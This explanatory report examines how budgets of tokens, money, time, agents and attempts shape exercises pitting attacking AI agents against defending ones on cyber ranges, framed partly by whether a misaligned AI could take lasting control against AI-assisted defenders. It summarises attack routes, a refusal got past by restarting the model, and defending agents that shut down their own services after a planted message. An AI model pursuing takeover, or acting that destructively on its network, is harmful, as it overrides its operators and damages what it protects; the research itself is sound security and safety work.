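# How much compute, model access and time to give each side when attacking AI is tested against defending AI

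## What does an exercise between attacking and defending AI measure?

In an attack-and-defence exercise, some AI systems try to break into a target, nearly always a computer network, and others try to keep them out. Security researchers run these exercises to find out how well current AI can hack and whether it can help people defend networks. AI safety researchers also want to know whether a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could take lasting control of the world if people used other AI systems to resist it.

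The result of an exercise depends a good deal on each side's budget, which is the money, computation and time it may use, the number of AI programs it may run and the number of tries it gets. An attacker that fails within an hour may succeed within a day, and a defender with one AI program on one machine is usually worse placed than one with a program on every machine. Whoever designs the exercise therefore determines part of the result by setting these budgets.

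### One exercise from start to finish

The attackers and defenders are agents built on large language models. A language model reads and writes text, measured in tokens of about three quarters of an English word each. It cannot act on a network by itself, so engineers connect it to tools and run it in a loop. On each turn, the model reads the record so far and writes a command, ordinary software executes the command, and the output is added to the record for the next turn. *When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn as a random map from the current text and working notes to an action plus updated text and notes. Inference compute is the computation used to run the trained model throughout this loop, as opposed to the computation used to train it.

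The network is usually a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) used one with 30 machines: ten web servers, ten employees' computers and ten databases. The machines held 30 flags, planted markers that an attacker can collect only by getting in. The attacking agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It worked from a computer stocked with standard hacking tools and knew where to start, but it had no map of the network and no passwords. Every session ended after 60 minutes, which limited spending.

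With no defender, the agent collected its first flag at minute 22 and finished with 20 of the 30. It got into the web servers through a software flaw public since 2017, guessed a default password to gain full control of them, and used login keys it found there to reach the employees' computers. It never found the route to the databases, so it missed the other ten flags.

The researchers then added defending agents, which read system logs and network traffic at intervals and can add firewall rules, stop suspicious programs, change passwords, cut a machine off from the rest or set up decoys. Unlike the attacker, a defending agent knows the layout of the network and has the administrator's passwords. When the researchers placed one agent on one machine, the attacker still took between 18 and 21 flags, because many other machines had the same weaknesses. The attacker captured no flags when they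 placed an agent on each of the 30 machines, or when they used a single central agent with control over all of them. With Opus 4.6 defending, the 30 agents cost $63 and the central agent cost $1.31.

The defenders won largely by setting every firewall to refuse traffic by default, which the researchers say left every server unreachable. That would be a serious problem for a real company, but the score counted only flags, so the defenders lost no points for it. The exercise therefore measured how well an agent can shut intruders out of a network when it doesn't have to keep the network useful.

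### Why a test without defenders leaves the main question open

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call a cyber range static when nothing in it changes except in response to the attacker. Most of the best-known results come from static ranges. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called "The Last Ones". It simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. AISI added that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

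AISI has since introduced a harder range, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Automated protection software was running on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

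So a static range shows what an AI can do when no one is defending the network. An AI that fails there despite a generous budget would very probably fail on the same network with defenders in it. Success is a much weaker guide to how the AI would do against defenders. On the 30-machine network, the same attacker went from 20 flags to none once a competent defender was present, and no one could have predicted the second score from the first.

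Part of the reason is that noise has no consequences on a static range. An attacker can scan every machine and try thousands of passwords, and the network stays as it was. Against a defender, each of those actions can lead to a blocked connection or a changed password. The Opus 4.6 attacker was told to work quietly but was loud anyway, which made it easy to detect. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count this as a limitation, since it probably makes their defenders look better than they are. A future attacker that had learned to be quiet would be harder to detect and might do much better.

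If a new model doubles the score on a static range, that shows progress in attack. But the people defending networks may have the same model, or one nearly as good, and it may help them find flaws, read logs and react faster. The balance between the sides could then move either way, or hardly at all. This balance is what matters for takeover, because a misaligned AI would have to beat opponents who have AI too, and keep beating them. Static results cannot show whether it could, however steep their trend. AISI said in May 2026 that its own estimates of fast growth in hacking ability do not show how these abilities will perform against defended company systems (reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, 2026).

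### Comparing skill and forecasting a conflict

An exercise between attacking and defending AI can serve two purposes. One is to compare skill, by testing whether a model is better at attacking or defending and whether it is better than last year's model at either. The other is to forecast who would win a real conflict if an AI with certain resources attacked an organisation with certain resources.

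The 60-minute limit in the 30-machine exercise is sensible for comparing skill, because both sides had the same amount of time and, in some sessions, the same model. It is an odd choice for forecasting real attacks, because a real intruder has no reason to leave after an hour, and human experts can need days or weeks for attacks of this kind. A real defender also wouldn't be free to make every server unreachable throughout the attack.

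Someone comparing skill will lean towards equal budgets, in which both sides get the same amount of some stated resource, so that a difference in results reflects ability rather than resources. Someone making a forecast wants each side to have what it would plausibly have in the scenario at hand, and those realistic budgets will usually be unequal. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, similarly recommend that evaluators in AI testing generally justify their choice of budget by the aim of the test, the setting in which people will use the model, or the kind of actor the test is meant to represent. They point out that results with large budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, while results with small budgets show what actors with fewer resources could manage.

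### What a budget counts

Giving each side "the same amount" could mean holding any of at least eight things equal. For each one, the table gives a limit or quantity from an actual test, where there is one. The figures for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems, come from the survey of published tests by McFadyen and colleagues.

| Unit | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones |
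| Money | The bill for using the model | $2 per problem in the original SWE-Bench Pro tests |
| Arithmetic operations | Calculations on the chips | Hard for outsiders to count, as the size of a closed model is often secret |
| Clock time | Minutes or hours from start to finish | 60 minutes on the 30-machine network |
| Tool calls or turns | Commands issued, or trips round the agent's loop | 50 to 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro |
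| Agents | Copies of the AI at work | One central defender, or 30 separate ones |
| Attempts | Fresh starts | Ten on The Last Ones |
| Machines to protect | The size of the defender's job | 30 |

Evaluators often leave these limits out of their reports. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on tests in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They found no token limit in 42, no time limit in 47 and no cost limit in 57. These omissions matter because tokens, time and cost do not convert into one another at a fixed rate, so holding one equal will generally make another unequal.

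Equal money can buy the two sides different numbers of tokens. If each side gets $100, and the attacker's model costs $1 per million tokens while the defender's costs a tenth of that, the attacker can use 100 million tokens and the defender a billion. Actual prices differ by more. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that a run of 100 million tokens on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, roughly $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, $85 buys about seven billion tokens of DeepSeek V4-Pro. A weaker model presumably accomplishes less per token, so neither equal money nor equal tokens gives the two sides equal means. Equal tokens also don't mean equal compute, because a large model does more calculation per token than a small one.

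A token count can include a lot of rereading. McFadyen and colleagues count both what the model reads and what it writes in their budgets, and an agent rereads its growing record on every turn. If each turn adds c tokens and the model rereads the whole record each time, the total after n turns is c × n(n + 1)/2, so going from 50 turns to 250 multiplies the tokens by about 25. When the researchers used their own recordings to convert turn limits on SWE-Bench Pro into tokens, 50 turns came to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million, a factor of 34. Two agents with the same number of turns can therefore use very different numbers of tokens if one keeps a longer record than the other.

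A limit on clock time affects slow models more than fast ones. On Zero Energy, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while the median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. A 24-hour limit would not have affected a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra but would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, even though both models could complete the task. A low token limit would have stopped both. In some tests on shorter hacking tasks, AISI has capped usage at 2.5 million tokens, which GPT-6.2 Astra would use in about half an hour at its average pace on Zero Energy.

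The number of attempts is part of the attacker's budget, but it is easy to overlook because evaluators tend to treat attempts as repetitions of a measurement. For an attacker who can keep trying, ten attempts of 100 million tokens each are also one attack with a billion tokens. If three of the ten succeed, the estimated chance of success with a budget of one attempt is about 30%. With a budget of ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, if the attempts were independent and failure had no consequences. On a defended network, the 97% figure would need adjusting because a failed attempt may warn the defender.

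How a side divides its total tokens also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, using the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens across ten runs raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Giving both sides the same total doesn't settle how each divides it, so the rules have to specify who decides.

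The number of machines complicates only the defender's budget. Suppose the attacker has 10 million tokens on a 30-machine network. If the defence has one agent per machine, each with the same budget as the attacker, it has 300 million tokens. If the two sides have equal totals, the defence has about 333,000 tokens per machine. A designer could describe either arrangement as equal. Thirty budgets also may not be thirty times as useful as one, since the central agent in the exercise above did as well as the 30 separate agents at about a fiftieth of the cost.

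The compute a defender needs also depends on how much activity it has to monitor, which has little to do with the attacker's effort. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a design for automated network defence, includes a calculation for a network that produces 167 log entries per second at about 1,400 tokens each. A model that read every entry during an eight-minute attack would read 167 × 480 × 1,400, or roughly 112 million tokens. That is more than GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median attack on Zero Energy, which lasted over 15 hours, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ. Reading those eight minutes of logs would cost $560 with Claude Opus 4.7 and $17 with the small model GPT-4o mini.

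Few defenders would have the model read everything. *BlueSTAR* compares this with an arrangement that uses fewer tokens by filtering first, so that the model processes about 650 tokens once a minute, or about 5,000 over the whole attack. Giving both sides the same token budget could therefore leave a defender that reads everything with far too few tokens, and one that filters first with far more than it needs.

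A side's budget can include limits on risk as well as on compute and time. Qi and colleagues define the attacker's budget as three limits, written Γ = ⟨c_tok, c_time, c_risk⟩: the most tokens it may use across all calls to the model, the most clock time it may take, and the highest risk of detection it may accept. The risk limit should be included because a real intruder often has to choose between going fast and staying hidden. Detection risk is also the hardest of the three to measure without opponents. Qi and colleagues leave defenders who adapt out of their study, so their detection risk is an estimate that no defender tests. A defender would need a corresponding limit on how much it may disrupt its own network. The defenders on the 30-machine network had no such limit and took full advantage of that freedom.

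## What budgets have past exercises given each side, and what happened?

Few exercises have run attacking AI and defending AI at the same time. Those described here mostly fixed the time limit and the choice of model but did not control spending. None kept tokens or money equal between attack and defense.

### Fifteen-minute matches between identical teams

The defenders on the 30-machine network could shut everything down without losing points. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 earlier matches in which a team would lose points by shutting down its services. The matches ran on a platform from Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking practice. In each match, two teams defended their own copies of the same vulnerable machine while attacking each other's. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its own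 services running.

Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, and all four ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model. Each match lasted 15 minutes. The two sides were equal in model, machine, time and number of agents, but the defending agent had more access. It had the administrator's password for its machine, while the attacking agent had only its target's network address.

The 23 matches produced 46 results for each role. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 of them (54.3%), and attackers got into the opposing machine in 13 (28.3%). If the two roles were equally successful, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But defenders patched a flaw and kept every service running in only 11 cases (23.9%), and they also kept the attacker out in only seven (15.2%). Neither of these rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

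Forty-six results are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that attack and defence were near parity. The researchers calculate that the gap between breaking in and patching without disruption could be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. They also made the test for defence stricter but not the test for attack, which required only a first foothold. Attackers captured a flag in six cases and took full control of the machine in one, or about 2%. Defenders achieved complete defence in 15.2% of cases, which compares well with that rate. The comparison between the roles therefore depends on how much each side has to achieve, whatever its budget.

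It also isn't clear how many attacks the defenders stopped. Attackers failed to get in 33 times, but the defender had patched something and kept its services running in only seven of those cases. In some of the others, the attacker may have missed the flaw or botched the attack, and the researchers say they couldn't always tell which.

Spending was not matched between the two teams either. The reported totals are $112.18 for the first team and $82.03 for the second, but three of the 46 entries are missing and the rest add up to about $115 and $78. In one match the first team spent $11.87 and the second $1.83, and neither captured anything. Eleven matches had a winner. Both teams' spending is recorded for ten of those, and the bigger spender won five. The second team, which spent less overall, won nine of the 11.

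That isn't evidence that compute makes no difference. The bills differed because of how the agents happened to behave, and no one deliberately gave one team more than the other. An agent that gets stuck may also run up a bill. The totals can't be used to tell whether attack cost more than defence, because each team's bill covers both of its agents.

These budgets are small compared with those in tests without defenders. By the researchers' count, a team's attacker and defender together used about 300,000 tokens in an average match, while AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. Fifteen minutes was also too short for many attacks, so a match like this mostly measures which team can do something useful quickly. One attacking agent found a way to take full control of its target but ran out of time before capturing a flag. Limits on how fast the agents could query the model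 slowed them further, and people sometimes redirected an agent that had gone astray.

### One hour on six or thirty machines

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave both sides an hour, first on a network of six machines and then on the 30-machine network described earlier. They placed defenders in the same three ways on both networks. Claude Opus 4.6 did all the attacking. For defence, they compared it with alias2-mini, a much smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. Alias Robotics, which employs most of the researchers, makes alias2-mini.

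| Placement of defenders | Flags taken, 6 machines | Defenders' bill (Opus 4.6 / alias2-mini) | Flags taken, 30 machines | Defenders' bill (Opus 4.6 / alias2-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | None | 20 of 30 | None |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | $10.39 / $7.88 | 18 to 21 of 30 | About $2 / $2.65 to $15 |
| One agent per machine | 0 of 6 | $11 / $51 | 0 of 30 | $63 / $2.15 |
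| One central agent | 0 of 6 | $2.81 / $6.41 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 / $2.05 |

As a defender, the small model, alias2-mini, matched the large one, Opus 4.6, to within one flag throughout this table. In attacks on eight undefended networks with 164 flags in total, Opus 4.6 captured 67 and alias2-mini captured none. So defending these networks took far less capability than attacking them, at least when the defender already had the passwords and could close whatever it liked.

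Giving each side an hour also favored the defenders. Opus 4.6 took between four and 15 minutes to secure a machine, and alias2-mini took between three and five. Without a defender, the attacker captured its first flag at minute 29 on the small network and minute 22 on the large one, so even the slower defender could finish its main work before the attacker would have captured anything. A faster attacker might have reached some machines before the defender secured them.

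The results report only the defenders' spending, so readers can't calculate how many dollars of defence it took to stop a dollar of attack. Some of the reported costs are also odd. Six copies of alias2-mini cost $51 while 30 copies cost $2.15, and the central Opus 4.6 agent cost less on 30 machines than on six. It is clear enough that with Opus 4.6 the central agent cost less than 30 separate ones (a later section explains why), but the exact saving may not be reliable.

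The flag counts have a similar problem, because the researchers report one result for each arrangement and don't say how many times they ran it. In one session the attacker took 21 flags from the large network with a defender present, one more than it took without one. Differences of a flag or two are therefore probably noise. The fall from 20 to zero is much too large to be noise, and it happened with both models and both of the stronger placements.

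The servers that became unreachable on the 30-machine network raise a more serious doubt. The defenders had been instructed that keeping services running was critical, yet one agent locked itself out of the machine it was protecting. In the 15-minute matches, defenders' success fell by more than half when uptime was counted. The two sets of tests used different models and networks, so the drop might not be the same size on the 30-machine network, but counting uptime would surely have made the clean sweep there look much worse.

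### Longer sessions with a head start

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two larger ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company that builds exercises for governments and armed forces. One simulates a technology company with about 20 machines. The other, a military exercise, simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 machines between them. Here the defender had a 30-minute head start, a map of the network, the passwords and the monitoring software. Both sides could start extra agents, and the sessions had no fixed end.

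With no one defending the company, Opus 4.6 found 13 machines and took control of 11 in a little over four hours. Against an Opus 4.6 defender, it controlled six machines at the end of 12 hours, but it also stole the passwords for every user account, which gave it control of the network. Against an alias2-mini defender, it took 11 machines in four hours and 45 minutes, about the same as with no defender. On the military range, it took no machines against either defender.

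The Opus 4.6 defender changed all the users' passwords but lost the company because it overlooked the factory passwords on the monitoring software. The attacker used them to log in, found a record of the defender's commands, and read one of the new passwords in it. The smaller model noticed the intruder after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for Opus 4.6, and removed malicious software that Opus 4.6 had left in place. But it changed no passwords, and four hours in it switched off password logins on its own machine without setting up another way to get in, which shut it out for the rest of the session. It had 66 agents running during the exercise, so the number of agents is evidently a poor measure of how much defence a side has.

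On the military range, the two models got the same score in different ways. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The alias2-mini defender put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker still failed, apparently because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, so this is weak evidence that a small model can defend a network of this kind.

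It also makes the value of the head start hard to judge. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call it critical to the Opus 4.6 defender's success because the new firewall rules were in place before the first scan. That is plausible, but alias2-mini made little use of the same half hour and also lost nothing. The paper reports no session without a head start on these ranges, so how much it contributed is unknown.

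How long the attacker had is at least as important. On the undefended military range, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take everything, and it took only three machines in the first four hours. The researchers ended the defended sessions after just under seven hours with Opus 4.6 and under five with alias2-mini, because the attacker had stopped making progress. The attacker took no machines in the seven hours against Opus 4.6, so that defender probably did slow the attack, but the sessions were too short to show whether it would have held for 48 hours. More time may not have helped the attacker in proportion, because in sessions of more than eight hours, the agents' records outgrew what the model could read at once, and the software that condensed them dropped passwords the agents had already found.

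Each of these defended results comes from a single run. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more runs on the same two ranges, five for each pairing of network and defending model. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker, and it imitated a different known hacking group in each of the five. The defender again had 30 minutes, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours. The researchers count all ten attacks on the company range as successful and all ten on the military range as defeated or stalled. They conclude that the layout of the network, not the size of the defending model, decided the outcome.

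The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second needs qualifying. On the company network, the attacker took an average of 9.8 machines when alias2-mini was defending and 4.6 when Opus 4.6 was, a considerable difference for the company. The split between the networks is also a little less clear than ten to nothing. In one run on the company network, Opus 4.6 confined the attacker to two firewalls, and the researchers scored this as a win for the attacker. In one run on the military range, the attacker also took two machines, but the researchers scored it as a successful defence because the defender's session had already ended when the attacker broke through. The defender therefore had a smaller time budget than the attacker in that run, which appears to have decided the result.

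The researchers argue that longer sessions would have changed nothing, since the attackers on the military range had begun repeating the same scans. They may be right, but five and a half hours is a short trial on a range where an unopposed attacker needed about 48.

How the defender used its head start mattered more than how fast it reacted. In one run, alias2-mini detected the attacker within eight minutes but still lost all 12 machines. The researchers found that the most useful single step was changing the factory passwords on security tools before the attacker arrived. They describe the head start as a best case for the defence and did not test a defender that starts with the intruder already inside.

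### A two-day competition with people on both sides

In the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect a network from volunteer hackers while handling routine business requests. One of the nine defending teams in the March 2026 regional final consisted entirely of AI. Two research fellows from Anthropic entered it, with 30 to 40 agents running on Claude. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) describes the event from the attackers' side. Qweary had built Swarnam, a group of Claude agents for attacking networks, and used it at the event, so he or she had an interest in promoting it.

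Anthropic paid for most of the tokens. It gave each student team $100 worth, and its own team had no limit. The attackers were originally going to share $100. Qweary complained that the experiment would be lopsided and asked for about $100 per person. Anthropic raised the allotment, though Qweary doesn't say by how much. Qweary also used a personal account. Something other than tokens may have held the attackers back. They lost a good part of the first day to trouble with the connection through which Anthropic logged their use, and at one point the model refused all attack work until Qweary restarted it.

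Almost nothing else was equal. About 30 human attackers took part over the two days, some with AI and some without, and they chose how to divide their attention among nine teams. The AI team had the same network and business requests as the students, but it did not have to protect a camera, a thermal printer or a control panel because its set-up could not connect to them.

The AI team came fifth of nine. It did worse on the measures closest to defence, keeping fewer services running than most student teams and losing more points to the attackers. It recovered points by answering business requests, so its overall rank partly reflects that work rather than defence. Qweary believes the team answered more requests than all the other teams combined, although the judges rejected over half of its answers as incomplete or nonsensical.

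In the most telling episode, attackers made almost no effort beyond sending the AI team a message hinting that some of its files and services had been tampered with. Soon afterwards, another attacker knocked out the team's router. When the router came back, the agents began shutting down their own services to remove intruders they now believed were there, and recovery took a long time. Qweary thinks the message caused this, which is probably right, though the router failure makes it hard to be sure. The team's unlimited tokens did not prevent the shutdowns and may have let it do more damage to itself.

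The previous year's result doesn't help much in judging progress. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude came sixth of nine in the 2025 regional final, where the attackers were human. The student teams and the attackers' tools were different in 2026, so the rise of one place is hard to interpret. In the 2025 qualifying round Claude came tenth of 28, and Anthropic notes that the attackers attacked it less aggressively than they attacked the human teams. When human attackers choose their targets, the exercise doesn't control how much effort goes into attacking each defender.

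### Contests with equal hardware or credits

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has run two contests that controlled resources more tightly. In the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in 2016, fully automated systems from competing teams attacked one another and repaired their own software, and DARPA gave each finalist the same hardware. The systems scanned for targets and installed patches on a closed network, according to Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. These systems predate today's language models, so their scores are weak evidence about current AI, but the contest's design is still usable as a template.

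The later AI Cyber Challenge gave its finalists equal credits for cloud computing and language models. The teams used the credits to find and repair software flaws and did not attack each other. The contest is therefore a precedent for allotting credits, but it doesn't show who wins when an attacker is present.

In the Cyber Grand Challenge, as in the 15-minute matches, teams had equal resources and each team both attacked and defended. A team could put most of its hardware into attack or most of it into defence. This is a fair way to find the best team, but it doesn't show what happens when an attacker and a defender have equal resources unless the organisers also record how each team divided its share.

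### The exercises side by side

| Exercise | Equal | Unequal | Not controlled or not reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute matches, Balassone and colleagues | Model, machine, time, agents per team | Defender had the password, attacker only an address | Tokens and money; help from people | Break-in 28.3%; patch 54.3%; patch with services up 23.9%; attacker also kept out 15.2% |
| One-hour sessions, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Time; model in some sessions | Defender's knowledge and passwords; up to 30 defending agents | Attacker's spending; repetitions; uptime | 20 of 30 flags undefended; 0 of 30 with one central agent or one per machine |
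| Longer sessions, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Model in half the defended runs | 30-minute head start; defender's knowledge and passwords | Spending; number of agents; length of session | Attacker won both runs on the company network and neither on the military one |
| Twenty further runs, *Synthetic APTs* | Model in half the runs | 30-minute head start; defender's knowledge and passwords | Spending; number of agents | By the researchers' count, attacker won 10 of 10 on the company network and 0 of 10 on the military one |
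| Collegiate competition 2026, Qweary | Network and business requests, apart from some devices | Tokens: no limit for the AI team, $100 per student team | Attackers' effort per team; their final token allotment | AI team fifth of nine, below most student teams on uptime |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Hardware per team | Nothing by design | Each team's split between attack and defence | Automated systems attacked and patched without human help |
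| AI Cyber Challenge | Cloud and model credits per team | No attacking side | Does not apply | Automated systems found and repaired flaws |

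## How much does extra compute help the attacker and the defender?

In the exercises described so far, nobody gave one side more tokens while holding everything else fixed, so their results can't show how much extra compute helps. The best evidence comes from tests of one side at a time. The attack tests are large and mostly agree, but there are few defence tests and their results disagree.

### What more tokens buy an attacker

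McFadyen and colleagues measured how success depends on budget by giving each agent one large budget and noting how many tokens it had used when it succeeded. They could then calculate the share of runs that would have succeeded under any smaller limit. When an agent's record grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued.

They drew these curves for two sets of AISI results. One set covers 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, short tasks in which the agent must find a weakness in a single system and retrieve a hidden flag. Ten models made five attempts at each puzzle, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The other set covers The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network from an earlier AISI study by Linus Folkerts and colleagues. Five models made five attempts at it, with up to 100 million tokens each.

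McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the score rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. On the puzzles, none of the ten models' curves had flattened by 50 million tokens. On the network, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The two whose curves had flattened were the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seems to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, Mythos Preview, which was already completing most of the steps. AISI made ten attempts of its own with an earlier version of Mythos Preview and found it still improving at 100 million tokens, so it isn't clear where the model's curve levels off.

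*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI wrote with the security company Irregular and published in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points for a 25-fold increase, or a little over five points per doubling. At the same rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

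Even so, attempts under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The model solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million to save a few dollars would have recorded those tasks as beyond the model's ability.

An attacker paying for the compute would care more about cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that on hard tasks this cost is high at small budgets, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as agents keep spending on attempts that have already gone wrong. To save money, an attacker would therefore abandon an attempt at some point and start again, if the target allowed it.

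Longer tasks need larger budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would need, for 78 hacking puzzles and 211 programming tasks. The two rise roughly in proportion, though with a lot of scatter. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If an exercise on that network gave each side 10 million, an attacker using any of those models would almost certainly fail to complete the attack, even if the defender did nothing.

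### Newer models make more of a large budget

The value of extra compute also depends on the model. McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's release date with how steeply its score rose with compute once it had begun to solve puzzles. The correlation was 0.94, where 1 would mean that newer models always had steeper curves. Newer models solved harder puzzles, solved them more consistently, and needed fewer tokens for the puzzles they could solve.

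AISI also expresses this effect as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best current models, AISI estimates an increase from roughly two hours to 14. The trend in time horizons over the past year is also about 60% steeper when measured at the higher limit.

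The 14-hour figure needs some caution. In an account of its earlier time-horizon measurements, AISI reports that the longest task in its set was 12 hours long, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with only 2.5 million tokens. The tasks are therefore too easy to show how much a large budget adds for the strongest models. There is good evidence that extra compute helps newer models more, but the size of the gain for the strongest models is partly extrapolated.

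A budget chosen for last year's models may therefore be too small for this year's. A limit that made little difference to an older attacker could keep a newer one performing well below its full ability.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An attacker can spend extra tokens on a longer attempt or on more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of one long run with ten short ones, mentioned earlier, covered five sets of tasks outside hacking. Splitting the tokens across short runs helped most on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where the success rate rose by 28 points. It helped much less where the agent works in an environment that keeps the effects of its earlier actions. The gain was six points on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and about three on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems.

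Ten short runs overtook one long run only near the top of the budget range, at between 5 and 10 million total tokens on TerminalBench and between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets, each short run ended before it could get far enough. On TerminalBench, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run even at the full budget.

A computer network also keeps the effects of earlier actions, and an intruder builds on passwords and access already gained. So an attacker with a limited budget would probably do better with one long run than with repeated fresh starts. But McFadyen and colleagues didn't test this on hacking tasks. Their short runs also shared nothing with one another, so the results don't cover a group of agents that pool what they find, which could do much better than ten separate attempts.

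These curves also don't include a defender, who would have more time to respond to a longer attempt, so the gains could level off sooner than they show.

### Evidence that defence gains less

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two sides. It tested the same kind of agent on attack puzzles and on investigations of past break-ins, changing only the tools. The attack tasks were the 39 puzzles of Cybench, a public collection taken from hacking competitions. The investigations were 31 scored questions from a version of Boss of the SOC, a competition run by the software company Splunk. Players search a fictional company's logs to work out how intruders defaced its website and infected its systems with ransomware. The agents attempted every puzzle and question three times, with a cap on the cost of each attempt.

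On the attack puzzles, DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded 76.1% of the time with a $0.80 spending cap and 86.4% with a $2.10 cap. On the investigations, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9% of the available points. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defensive investigation doesn't improve with budget the way attack does, and that choosing searches carefully matters more.

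Both attack figures come from a single set of attempts. The researchers calculated the lower score by counting every attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure, so raising the cap could never reduce the score. The investigation figures come from two separate sets of attempts, which can differ by chance. The estimated gain is 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 6.9.

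Doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 also didn't lead the agent to spend more. The attempts cost a total of $43.50 under the lower cap and $39.29 under the higher one, an average of less than 50 cents each. Most attempts evidently ended for reasons other than money. One was a separate limit of 250 messages, which stopped eight of the 93 attempts under the lower cap and 14 under the higher one. So we can learn very little from this comparison about what a defender could do with twice the compute.

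A fairer test applies the same method to both kinds of task. Kassianik and colleagues did this by taking attempts made under the full spending cap and recalculating their scores as if the cap had been $0.80.

| Model | Attack puzzles, $0.80 to $2.10 | Investigations, $0.80 to $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 91.3% to 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.4% | 73.0%, no change |
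| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.1% | 74.1% to 81.0% |

DeepSeek v4 Flash again gained nothing on the investigations, so its flat result isn't only an accident of comparing two runs. Claude Opus 4.8 also gained much more on attack. But GPT-5.5 gained more on investigation, by 6.9 points to 2.6. A fourth model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, gained four points on investigation, but its attack attempts had a cap of only $0.75 and so can't show what a larger one would do. (Several other models refused many of the attack tasks, which a later section takes up.)

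Some of these differences arise because scores can't exceed 100%. Claude Opus 4.8 had less than nine points left to gain on the investigations, as did GPT-5.5 on the attack puzzles. This limit can't explain why DeepSeek v4 Flash gained nothing on the investigations, where it had 27 points left to gain.

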